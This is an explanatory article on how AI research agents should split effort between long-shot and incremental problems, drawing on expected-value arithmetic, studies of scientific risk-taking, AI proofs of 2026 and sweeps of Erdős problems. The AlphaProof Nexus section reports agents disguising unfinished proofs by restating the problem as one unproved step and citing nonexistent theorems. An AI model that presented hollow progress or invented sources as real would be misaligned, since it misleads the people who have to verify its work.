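# How AI research agents should split effort between long shots and incremental problems

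## What it means for an AI agent to choose a research problem

An AI research agent proposes, runs and interprets research with little step-by-step human direction. It is built on a large language model of the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. It reads papers, writes and debugs code, runs experiments and uses the results to decide what to try next, often for hours at a stretch. By late 2026 these systems do much of this well. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), from the AI developer Anthropic, reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May. Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program four times faster; in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview achieved an average speedup of about 52-fold. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August,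 agents in the company's research organisation were putting in 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday. AI systems have also proved mathematical conjectures that had stood for decades or longer.

An AI agent, or whoever runs it, can spend a month of computing on a problem it probably won't solve, but whose solution would change a field, or on a series of small problems it will mostly solve. Choosing well takes what researchers call *research taste*, the ability to judge which problems, approaches and experiments are worth pursuing before anyone knows how they will turn out.

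### Problem, approach and next experiment

Choosing what to research involves decisions at three levels. The broadest is the problem, or which question to work on. Below that is the approach, or which method to use. The narrowest is the next experiment, which may be run within hours and is chosen based on the latest results.

In a project at Anthropic, AI agents designed every experiment themselves, but people picked the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The problem was an open question in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of compute, though the result did not transfer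 cleanly to production-scale models. The project is good evidence that agents can choose approaches and experiments when given a well-posed problem with a numerical score, but it is no evidence about whether they would have picked that problem.

Anthropic has measured more directly how well models choose a single next step. Its staff picked 129 moments from real research sessions in early 2026 when a researcher had taken a detour. They showed various models only the work up to that point and asked what each would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Anthropic's best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and its best of April 2026 won 64%. Because the staff selected moments where the researcher's choice had room for improvement, the 64% does not show that the model has better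 judgment than researchers in general, and the rise over five months is more informative.

There is less evidence about how well AI agents choose problems, and it is less favorable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked models to design new AI evaluations, which is close to asking them what is worth measuring. Its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six models seven recent papers on language processing and had them propose small experiments, with no suggested direction. AI judges rated 194 of the 415 proposals sound, valuable and new, but only about 5% of the experiments opened a new direction. Most of the rest checked the paper or built on it.

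Results from Epoch AI, a research group that tested models on its own staff's work, weakly support the same conclusion. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models averaged 65% in its tests. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the group's standard for employees. The tasks include planning research projects but also graphic design, so the average is only a rough measure for this purpose.

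Skill at one level may not carry over to another because the problems differ in structure. Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026), in *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*, borrow Herbert Simon's distinction between well-structured and ill-structured problems. A well-structured problem has a clear goal, well-defined methods and an unambiguous test of success. With an ill-structured problem, someone must first formulate the question, and that is much of the difficulty of research. Training widens the gap between models' skill at the two kinds of problem. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. This has worked well for code and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Newsroom America gives choosing a new research direction as an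 example.

An agent's success rate on assigned problems also doesn't show how well it would choose its own, because somebody has already removed the hopeless and pointless ones. Failures are just as hard to interpret, since a well-chosen problem can fail because of a badly designed experiment.

A claim that agents can or cannot choose their research means little unless we know which level it refers to, even though choices at one level affect the others. A few hundred choices of next experiment add up to a direction, even if nobody intended one, and an agent that can abandon an approach has some influence over which problems get solved.

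### Long shots and incremental problems

An agent can compare projects using four quantities: the chance of success *p*, the payoff *v* if the project succeeds, the cost *c*, and the delay before anyone learns whether it worked. Multiplying *p* by *v* gives the expected payoff, which is the average over many projects of the same kind. Dividing that by *c* gives the expected payoff per unit of budget.

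A *long shot* is a project with a low chance of success and a very large payoff if it succeeds. An *incremental problem* has a good chance of success and a modest payoff, and is usually a short step from existing work. Long shots tend to cost more and take longer, but they don't have to. An agent may be able to try a wild idea in an hour. The other two combinations need less discussion, because a project that will probably fail and would hardly matter if it worked isn't worth funding, and someone has usually already taken up a project that is both easy and hugely valuable.

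An experiment may be valuable even if it contradicts its own hypothesis. In Kanke's study, each agent set a threshold in advance that its result had to pass. AI reviewers judged the evidence informative in half of the sound experiments that missed their threshold, mostly as evidence against the hypothesis. *Project risk* is therefore the chance that a project yields nothing of value, which can be much smaller than the chance that it fails to confirm its hypothesis.

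Project risk is unrelated to danger to people. An attempt to prove a famous conjecture in number theory may have a project risk of 99% and endanger nobody. Searching software for security flaws can have a tiny project risk and still be dangerous. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities within weeks, in a programme meant for defence. The same reliability would make such a search dangerous if an attacker ran it. How much project risk an agent accepts therefore does not show whether it is reckless or safe.

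Cost has always been a major factor in choosing research problems. Ting and colleagues distinguish the *pursuit* of ideas, which means deciding which to work on, from both generating ideas and accepting them as knowledge. They quote the philosopher C. S. Peirce, who thought that testing hypotheses was so expensive that economy would override every other consideration. Agents eliminate almost all of the human labour in a test, but not the computing. Cheaper testing does not settle what to test. If the cost of long shots and of incremental problems falls by the same proportion, the comparison between them does not change.

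### A budget of 100

Suppose a laboratory has a budget of 100 units. An incremental project uses 1 unit, succeeds 80% of the time and is worth 1 when it succeeds. A long shot uses 10 units, succeeds 2% of the time and is worth 500 when it succeeds. The laboratory can run 100 incremental projects or 10 long shots.

| Plan | Chance of success, each | Expected total value | Chance of getting nothing |
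|---|---|---|---|
| 100 incremental projects | 80% | 80 | practically zero |
| 10 long shots | 2% | 100 | 82% |
| 10 long shots, if the true rate is lower | 1% | 50 | 90% |

The long shots have a higher expected value, 100 compared with 80. But each has a 98% chance of failing, so if they succeed or fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is about 82% (0.98^10). If all ten depend on one shared assumption, so that they either all succeed or all fail, the chance of getting nothing rises to 98%, while the expected value stays at 100.

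If the true success rate is 1%, the long shots are worth 50 and the incremental projects are easily the better choice. The two plans break even at 1.6%, so the decision depends on whether the true rate is above or below that, and nobody knows such rates well. The payoff matters just as much because it is multiplied by the success rate. At a 2% success rate, the long shots only tie with the incremental plan if a success is worth 400 instead of 500.

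Results from long shots reveal little about their true success rate. A research director might start out thinking that rates of 1% and 2% are equally likely. If all ten long shots then fail, the director should raise the probability of the lower rate only from 50% to 53%, because ten failures in a row would usually happen at either rate. A hundred failures in a row, at ten times the budget, would raise it only to 73%. By contrast, a hundred incremental projects are enough to estimate their success rate to within about eight percentage points either way, and an error of that size would not change their total value by much. Those hundred results may also arrive within weeks, while the ten long shots may take years.

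Kanke tested whether agents can estimate their chances of success by having them forecast whether each of their experiments would pass its threshold. Kanke scored the forecasts by the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The agents scored 0.192, better than the 0.240 from always quoting the success rate seen on the other papers. But a fresh copy of the same model, which had read only the paper and the written proposals, forecast about as accurately as the agent that had done the background research. The experiments were also small, with at most 45 minutes to implement each, and 37% passed their thresholds. Telling a one-in-fifty project from a one-in-a-hundred project is much harder, and no study of this kind shows that agents can do it.

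### Who chooses now

At present, people choose the research problems. In May 2026 METR published a risk assessment, covering February and March, of agents inside four companies that build the most advanced models. Kanke reports that METR found no evidence that any of the four relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. This doesn't prove that none did, but the companies' later accounts agree with the finding. Anthropic wrote in June that people supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method, and that large gaps persist in Claude's judgment about which goals to choose. In September OpenAI wrote that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

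OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, using Epoch AI's division of AI research into six phases. The first phase, "Decide", covers what to work on, what to continue and where to allocate resources. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. This figure deserves less weight than the company's statement about who sets priorities, because the amount of text is a poor measure of influence. An agent can drop a project in one sentence, while building it takes thousands of lines. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours needed at least one intervention, which is another sign of human steering.

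This arrangement is becoming somewhat harder to maintain as AI speeds up research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to that summary, capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and most of the acceleration was probably due to AI doing AI research. Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the estimate is even roughly right, each human decision about what to study now commits far more work than it did two years ago. People must then either make those decisions faster and with less thought or hand some of them to AI.

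Scientists may also hand the choice of problems over to AI without noticing. Ting and colleagues warn that scientists' criteria for what is worth pursuing are largely tacit, and so can drift towards whatever AI makes easy. A department whose agents finish incremental problems overnight is likely to find reasons to prefer them, even if a person approves every one.

### Four answers

There are four main views on where agents' effort should go. One is to give agents the long shots, because an agent can fail a hundred times without ruining a career or getting discouraged. Another is to give them incremental problems, where they are most reliable. Anthropic argues that most progress in AI research comes from such work anyway, because paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart. A third is to spread many agents over a *portfolio*, a set of projects chosen together, so that the funder judges the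 whole and a rare success can make up for the failures. The last is to have people choose the problems and agents carry out the work.

That last answer differs from the others because it specifies who chooses the problems but not which ones they should choose. People could keep that choice for themselves and still assign every agent to long shots.

Much of the disagreement is about facts. People disagree about whether tolerating failure produces more breakthroughs or mainly more failures, and whether anyone, human or machine, can recognise in advance which unlikely projects deserve funding. Other relevant questions are what agents pick without instructions, and whether a developer can specify an appetite for project risk precisely enough to train it into a model and then check the model's choices against good human judgment. Someone who thinks experts can tell a project with a 2% chance of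 success from one with a 1% chance has reason to back carefully chosen long shots, while someone who thinks nobody can will want either many cheap bets or none.

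## The case for giving agents the long shots

In the budget of 100 units, every success added its own value to the total. People who would give agents the long shots reply that much of science doesn't work that way. Once one proof settles a conjecture, a second is worth far less. A laboratory that needs an antibiotic needs one compound that works, and fifty near misses don't replace it. Where only the best result counts, a method that usually fails can be better than one that is reliably decent, given enough attempts. Agents make it easier to reach that number because they have greatly reduced the resources each attempt takes.

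### When only the best result counts

Suppose one method always scores 0.6 out of 1, while another has a 5% chance of scoring 1 and otherwise scores 0. On a single try the reliable method is far better, because the risky one has an expected score of only 0.05. But the chance that the risky method fails in all of *n* independent tries is 0.95^n, so its expected best score rises to 1 − 0.95^n, while the reliable method's stays at 0.6.

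| Independent tries | Best score, reliable method | Expected best score, risky method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.401 |
| 17 | 0.6 | 0.582 |
| 18 | 0.6 | 0.603 |
| 50 | 0.6 | 0.923 |

When only the best score counts, the risky method overtakes the reliable one at 18 tries. If the scores were added up instead, it would never overtake. Over 50 tries, the reliable method's scores would total 30 and the risky method's would total 2.5 on average. So the argument applies to work where one success makes the other attempts irrelevant, such as proving a theorem or finding a material with a given property, but not to maintaining a dataset or replicating published studies, where each piece is useful by itself.

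The case for long shots also applies when a risky method can partly succeed. Suppose the scores of two methods follow bell curves, the first with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, the second with an average of 40 and a standard deviation of 15. The second method scores lower on average, but its expected best score is higher from the fourth try onwards. After 100 tries, the expected best score is about 63 for the first method and 78 for the second.

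Payoffs in science are also very uneven, so the best results matter more. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reviews mathematical results that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026, covering 372 open problems. It rates at least three of the results at the level of a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Those three cover about 1% of the problems, but a policy that had produced the other 369 results and missed them would have lost a large part of the value.

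### Why human scientists play safe

Human scientists take few long shots. Supporters of long shots think this has more to do with how scientists earn a living than with accumulated wisdom that agents should copy.

In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2015) used millions of abstracts from MEDLINE, a database of medical literature, to examine the choices biomedical researchers make. They built a network linking chemicals that had been studied in the same paper. A traditional paper returned to known links, while an innovative one introduced a new chemical or a new link. Innovative papers were rare and more likely to have a high impact, but not by enough to make up for the risk of ending up with nothing to publish. To maximize their average citations, scientists should have taken even less risk than they did. Prizewinners used innovative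 strategies more often, so Foster and colleagues suggest that scientists who take the risk are hoping for extraordinary recognition. MEDLINE contains only published work, so the researchers could not count failed projects directly.

This finding is about the rewards to scientists, not the value to science. A project that is a bad bet for a person with one career can still be a good bet for society, which benefits from everyone's successes.

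*Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2024) uses a model from the economics of contracts to explain why scientific communities don't simply pay more for risky work. A funder sees results but cannot see how hard a researcher worked or how risky the project was, so it cannot tell whether a failure came from a worthwhile risk or from a lack of effort. To get researchers to work, the funder has to reward visible results, and this pushes researchers towards projects that reliably produce some.

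Suppose a researcher will work hard only if the expected bonus is at least 9 units of pay. With hard work, a safe project succeeds 90% of the time and a risky one 10% of the time, and without it neither succeeds. A bonus of 10 for success is just enough to make hard work on the safe project worthwhile, since 90% of 10 is 9. The risky project needs a bonus of 90, and nine times out of ten the researcher would work hard and receive no bonus. Researchers who rely on that income would want an even larger bonus to accept those odds. Gross and Bergstrom conclude that large enough prizes could induce risky research, but would leave scientists worse off. Since scientists largely set their own fields' rewards, they choose a system that favours steady output.

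Agents change both conditions behind this result. A developer can log every command an agent runs and every word it generates, so effort is no longer hidden. An agent also has no livelihood to protect from bad luck. A funder could pay for the computing whatever the outcome and use the log to check that the agent made a serious attempt. If financial insecurity holds human scientists back, funders who tolerate failure should also get more breakthroughs from people. Studies of science funding can test this prediction.

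Part of the problem remains, though. A log records how much an agent did, but an agent can spend days on a hopeless approach, and an expert has to take the time to tell a good failed attempt from a bad one. The people who run agents also still have careers and budgets to consider. A doctoral student who needs three papers has much the same reason as before to avoid a project that will probably yield none.

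Training can also reintroduce caution. If a developer rewards a model for its average score on single attempts, a method that always scores 0.6 gets twelve times the reward of one that scores 1 in 5% of cases and 0 otherwise. Rewarding the best of several attempts would avoid this. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) describes another route to caution, in simulated communities where successful laboratories produce more successors. Larger rewards for risky successes made risk-taking more likely to spread. But risky successes are hard to repeat, so the laboratories that achieve them leave fewer thriving successors. A population of agents could become more cautious in a similar way, even though no agent has anything to lose, if developers keep those with the steadiest records and train new models on their work.

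### Searching for novelty

In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), the AI researchers Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman give a different argument for backing unlikely projects. They argue that people usually achieve very ambitious goals without aiming at them, because the steps that lead to a distant goal seldom resemble it. The first electronic computers needed vacuum tubes, but the inventors of vacuum tubes weren't trying to build a computer. Someone trying to build a computer in 1850 would have had no reason to work on vacuum tubes.

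Their evidence includes an experiment from *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011). A program evolved controllers for a simulated robot in a maze, keeping and varying the better ones in each generation. In one version, "better" meant finishing closer to the exit. In the other, called novelty search, it meant finishing far from where earlier robots had finished, and the exit played no part in the selection. The harder maze had dead ends close to the exit, so robots that got nearer to it mostly got stuck. Selection for closeness solved this maze in 3 of 40 runs, and novelty search solved it in 39.

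If research resembles the maze, agents should pursue whatever is new and interesting, even when nobody can say what it is for. Most such projects would lead nowhere, but a few would open routes nobody had planned. This supports long shots in a broad sense, but it counts against giving agents a list of famous problems, because those are the kind of distant objective that Stanley and Lehman distrust. They accept that aiming for a goal works when it is only a step or so away, though it is hard to tell when a goal is that close.

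Novelty was also easy to measure in the maze, and the walls limited how many new places there were. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, robots could keep finding new places outside forever, and novelty search rarely reached the exit. Research is similarly unbounded, so an agent could endlessly study combinations that nobody has tried because there is no reason to try them. Some judgment of what is interesting has to limit the search, and that judgment is a large part of research taste.

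### The proofs of autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that almost everyone regarded as long shots. People contributed more to some of the solutions than to others.

Bernhard Riemann posed the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, in 1859. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026. Alpöge had planned since student days to work on the problem, and chose the approach. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of the work. Alpöge started with a simplified setting that combined two ideas, then guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. From there, Alpöge wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, argues that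 current AI could not have proved it alone.

An earlier effort by OpenAI came closer to giving agents just the long shots. Willison (2026) quotes the company's description in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. On 1 September, OpenAI heard rumours that two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems had been solved. Each problem carries a $1 million prize, and mathematicians had settled only one by then. OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on all the open ones and a few other important problems. About 88 hours after the start, its agents resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for smooth fluid motion can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that they can, because the motion can develop a singularity in finite time.

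*AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* (Conover, 2026) reports that OpenAI used thousands of agents. *OpenAI耗时88小时攻克千禧年难题 成本达数百万美元* (3DM, 2026) gives more detail, but it comes from a Chinese games site and is a weak source. It reports that about 10,000 agents took part, that the project cost millions of dollars, and that Navier–Stokes accounted for about 130 billion of nearly 300 billion tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). If those figures are right, more than half of the tokens were spent on something other than Navier–Stokes, the problem that the agents solved.

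OpenAI also had some reason to think the problem was solvable. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked on it for almost a year and had a breakthrough on 15 August. Buckmaster says that OpenAI first prompted its model after information about their work had reached the company. A rumour that someone has solved a problem is good evidence that current methods can solve it, so the odds were probably better than for a famous problem picked at random. The run also covered the Riemann hypothesis, but OpenAI announced no proof of it. Alpöge and Claude found one in November. This is only weak support for Marcus's view that human guidance mattered, since they used a different model and had more time.

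People seem to have done less in two other cases. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) presents a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The company's models found the proof on 18 October. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that gives a counterexample settling the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), from Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal model found the argument and Anthropic's researchers confirmed it.

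Supporters of long shots can also point out that people badly underestimated the odds of proving the Riemann hypothesis. In August, before the proof appeared, Claude improved a bound on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which the hypothesis concerns, from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis, and Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged the problem no closer to a solution than a week earlier. Just before the proof appeared, the forecasting site Metaculus predicted one in 2035. Claude put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05%. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that forecasters with strong track records gave a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

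These misses suggest that people have been undervaluing long shots in mathematics. But they are weaker evidence than they look, because unexpected proofs get much more attention than problems that stay unsolved as forecast.

The Riemann proof also partly fits Stanley and Lehman's account. Alpöge aimed at a famous objective, which they would advise against, but some of the advances leading to the proof came before Alpöge and Claude's final effort. According to Mowshowitz, the timeline of those advances begins with a result OpenAI announced on 6 October, the day it released its large batch, and ends on 16 November.

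### How many attempts failed

Famous proofs are a poor guide to the success rate of long shots, because failed attempts usually go unpublished. Nobody knows how many mathematicians have spent a month working on a great problem with an AI model without success. The timeline for the Riemann proof lists advances, so the number of abandoned approaches is unclear even in that case.

OpenAI's October release is more useful because we know how many problems the model was given. According to Leech and colleagues, the company posed about 4,000 open problems to its model and released results on 372, or 9%. About 63% of those results were full solutions, equal to 6% of the problems posed, and another 27% of the results solved special cases. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs by 10 October.

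The attempts were cheap. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says each result took, on average, computing equivalent to roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. That covers only the successful attempts. There were about eleven attempts for each result and about seventeen for each full solution, so if failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each result cost $1,100 to $11,000 and each full solution $1,700 to $17,000. The most striking result in the batch, a partial step towards the Riemann hypothesis, did not come from this standard procedure and probably cost far more.

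Even with the failures included, these are very good prices for solutions to open problems. There is still a case for long shots in mathematics, then, although we don't know how many attempts failed. It is less clear which long shots to fund, because each million dollars spent on Navier–Stokes could have paid for between 90 and 900 more results like those in the October release, if enough similar problems remained.

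Success rates depend heavily on how hard the problems are and on who drew up the list, so the 9% rate should not be applied to other lists. Leech and colleagues mention an earlier OpenAI announcement with a rate of 45%. A Mastodon user, theHigherGeometer (2026), passed on a rumour that the company tried about 500 problems to get ten solutions, which would be 2%, though the rumour may be wrong.

### Recognising a success

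The best-of-many calculation assumes that someone can pick out the best result. In mathematics, a *verifier*, a procedure that checks a result reliably and with little effort, can often do this. Alpöge's proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. No person could have read it in a day, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in about that time (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several separate programs had checked the logic.

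Without such a verifier, more attempts also produce more false successes. Suppose the risky method again succeeds 5% of the time, and a reviewer accepts every real success but also 5% of the failures. Fifty tries then produce an average of 2.5 real successes and about 2.4 false ones, so nearly half of what the reviewer accepts is wrong. In medicine or materials science, telling real successes from false ones may take months of laboratory work, and checking then takes more work than the attempts did.

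Marcus makes the related objection that the Riemann proof relied on Mathlib, and that other fields have nothing like it. Hundreds or thousands of people built Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics, over several years. The objection is a good one, and it also means this long shot depended on a lot of incremental work.

A verifier confirms that a result is correct, but part of the result's value comes from understanding it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran separate computer checks, which finished without errors on 21 November. A day later, Rubinstein's draft guide for human readers was 265 pages long and still rested on thirteen unproved hypotheses. Mathematicians hope that the proof contains ideas they can use elsewhere, and finding them will take much longer than the checks did.

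### Repeated tries by the same model

The expected best score of 0.92 after 50 tries also depends on the tries being independent. Copies of one model have the same training, tend to make the same mistakes, and may choose the same problems.

Suppose a model has a 50% chance per try on one in ten problems, and no chance on the rest because they need an idea it never produces. Its average success rate on a first try is still 5%, the same as the risky method's. But 50 tries solve almost all of the problems within its reach and none of the others, so the expected best score is 0.10 instead of 0.92. The method that always scores 0.6 then does better, no matter how many copies of the model anyone runs.

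Current models probably lie between full independence and this extreme. The October release doesn't show where, because most of its results came from a single attempt. OpenAI could find out by running the model again on the roughly 3,600 problems that yielded no results. More copies would be worth buying if a second and third pass each solved nearly as many problems as the first. If new solutions soon became rare, the money would be better spent on a different model or a mathematician with a different idea.

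## The case for giving agents incremental problems

Supporters of incremental problems want agents to spend most of their effort on questions that they will probably answer and whose answers somebody can quickly confirm. The famous proofs of 2026 came from a field where a computer can check the answer, but supporters point out that most research has no such check. Agents also learn faster from incremental questions, and the small answers add up. A wrong answer to a small question wastes less of an expert's time than a doubtful claim to have solved a major one.

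### Learning from quick feedback

AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind agent that writes proofs in Lean, is a good example of what quick feedback can do. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes several versions. In the simplest, a language model writes part of a proof, Lean checks it, and the model uses any error message to revise it. A more elaborate version, which also built new attempts from promising old ones and could call on a specialised prover, solved nine statements from a list of open problems. The simple version later solved the same nine, though it cost more on the harder ones, so a good model and quick checking were enough for those problems.

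Lean's check helps much less when a problem is far beyond the agent's reach. Lean accepts or rejects a proof and gives no partial score, so the team had other models rank the unfinished proofs. But a long attempt at a hard problem can look like progress without containing any. In top-ranked failures, the agent had often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved step that restated the original problem in slightly different words. Other attempts relied on supposedly published theorems that didn't exist.

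Training has the same difficulty. Suppose a round of reinforcement learning uses eight attempts at a problem. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, all eight fail 85% of the time, leaving no successful attempt to reinforce. If each has a 50% chance, the eight attempts include both successes and failures 99% of the time.

Small results can also make later problems easier. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) notes that a model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean because the argument uses standard results that Mathlib lacks. An agent that adds one of those results removes an obstacle for every later attempt that needs it, including long shots. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao argues more broadly that AI's success in mathematics depends on models training on theories that people have spent centuries restating, connecting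 and working into textbooks.

### The long tail of little-studied problems

Tao has also argued that AI working alone is best suited to the many obscure problems. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem* summarises his reasoning. Experts have time for only a few problems, while an automated procedure that can attempt one can attempt thousands. Many obscure problems have straightforward solutions that nobody has looked for, and a problem that has been open for 50 years may never have been seriously attempted. Tao thought harder problems still needed people and AI working together.

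There are many such problems. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) describes a computer scan of nearly 35,000 papers in functional analysis, a single branch of mathematics, which found 42,483 passages that seemed to mention an open problem. In an earlier run on a smaller collection, the project found 140 questions that the literature had already answered and 116 whose answers followed from published results. Finding those answers is useful, even though it adds no new theorem.

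Solutions are also accumulating. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a review of papers that made substantial use of AI, lists 717 records of named open problems. Of these, 103 remain open and 93 have partial solutions, so at most 521 have full solutions. Like other collections of published results, the review can't be used to estimate a success rate.

Tao made the argument early in 2026, and the famous proofs of that autumn made part of it out of date. But the point about expert attention doesn't depend on models being weak, because a model that can prove a famous conjecture can also work through many neglected ones that mathematicians will never have time for.

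### Sweeps of the Erdős problems

The best evidence on the long tail comes from the thousands of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects them on a website. In August 2026 it listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026).

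Most reports of AI solving these problems leave out the number of attempts. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) examines a public register that, by 30 June, listed 57 problems as worked on by AI without significant human involvement. The register mixes full solutions with partial, incorrect and unchecked ones, and doesn't record how many problems people tried. Systematic sweeps, in which a team runs an agent on a fixed list of problems and reports every outcome, give a much better idea of the odds of success.

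In December 2025, a team led by Google DeepMind ran an agent called Aletheia on all 700 problems that the website then listed as open (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*). An AI checker rejected 488 of the answers and passed 212 to mathematicians, who could not give a clear verdict on 12. Of the remaining 200, 137 were fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were correct but pointless, because they answered a flawed or misread version of the question. Only 13 solved the intended problem, and the literature already contained solutions to nine of those.

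That left four new results, two of which solved only part of a problem. Feng and colleagues judged that none of the four would make a research paper by itself. They concluded that the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. This supports Tao's account of the long tail, but also suggests that solving the problems in it may be worth little.

The AlphaProof Nexus sweep, published in May 2026, covered the 353 statements from the list that volunteers had translated into Lean. Because Lean rules out faulty proofs but can't detect faulty translations, experts also checked the statements behind the nine successes. Those nine covered seven problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom count only four as unambiguously resolved. The agent did better on 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences, proving 44, or 9%.

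Bloom and Epoch AI's Adamczewski ran the third sweep on a very different selection of 68 conjectures, which Bloom chose for their interest and difficulty. Five models each had one attempt at every conjecture, with a limit of $300 per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two and the other four solved none.

| Sweep | Attempted | New solutions | Already in the literature | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia | 700 problems | 4, two of them partial | 9 | 137 wrong, 50 correct but pointless, 12 unclear, 488 rejected by the AI checker |
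| AlphaProof Nexus | 353 statements | 9, covering 7 problems | none reported | 344 without an accepted proof |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68 conjectures | 2 | none known | 66 without an accepted proof |

The rates of new solutions were 0.6%, 2.5% and 3%, which don't form a trend because the models, budgets and problems all differed. The agents failed on at least 97% of each list, so "incremental" is a misleading label for an obscure open problem. The payoff was incremental, though, at least in the first sweep. A sweep of obscure problems is a large set of attempts that each take little effort and are unlikely to succeed, and most would have a small payoff if they did.

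The failures also raise the cost of each solution. Tsoukalas and colleagues put the cost at a few hundred dollars per problem. If every attempt cost $300, each of the nine solved statements cost about $11,800 with the failures included. Failed attempts may well have cost more than successful ones because they ran to the limit. The two conjectures that GPT-6 Astra solved cost about $10,000 each.

Neither figure includes expert time. For Feng and colleagues, the longest and hardest step was checking whether a correct answer was new and addressed the intended question. They once counted nine new solutions, but the count fell to four as more experts reviewed them. Similarly, on Christmas morning in 2025, Kevin Barreto announced that he and Liam Price, both young enthusiasts, believed Problem 333 was the first Erdős problem solved entirely by AI. Within hours, someone else pointed out that Erdős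 had published a solution in 1977.

Such mistakes are easy to make because an "open" label is weak evidence that a problem is unsolved. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) explains that the label roughly means at least one mathematician searched the internet and found no solution. Scientific American reported that AI had helped get about 100 Erdős problems marked as solved, mostly by finding old solutions.

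### Validation as the bottleneck

The sweeps are one case of a wider problem. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) divides research into having ideas, searching for the best candidate, and validation (testing whether the idea is right). Agents have made the first two much easier, but validation still depends on slow laboratory work and a small number of experts.

For example, Gary Peltz of Stanford University chose two existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring, and DeepMind's Co-Scientist agent chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, two of the agent's drugs helped and neither of Peltz's did. Nobody could have known that the agent had chosen well without these tests, which take time because the cells have to grow, no matter how quickly the agent works.

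Mathematics has a milder version of the problem. Tao expects computer-checked proofs to pile up faster than people can explain them, review them and fit them into the rest of the field. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people were already posting AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human had read or would read.

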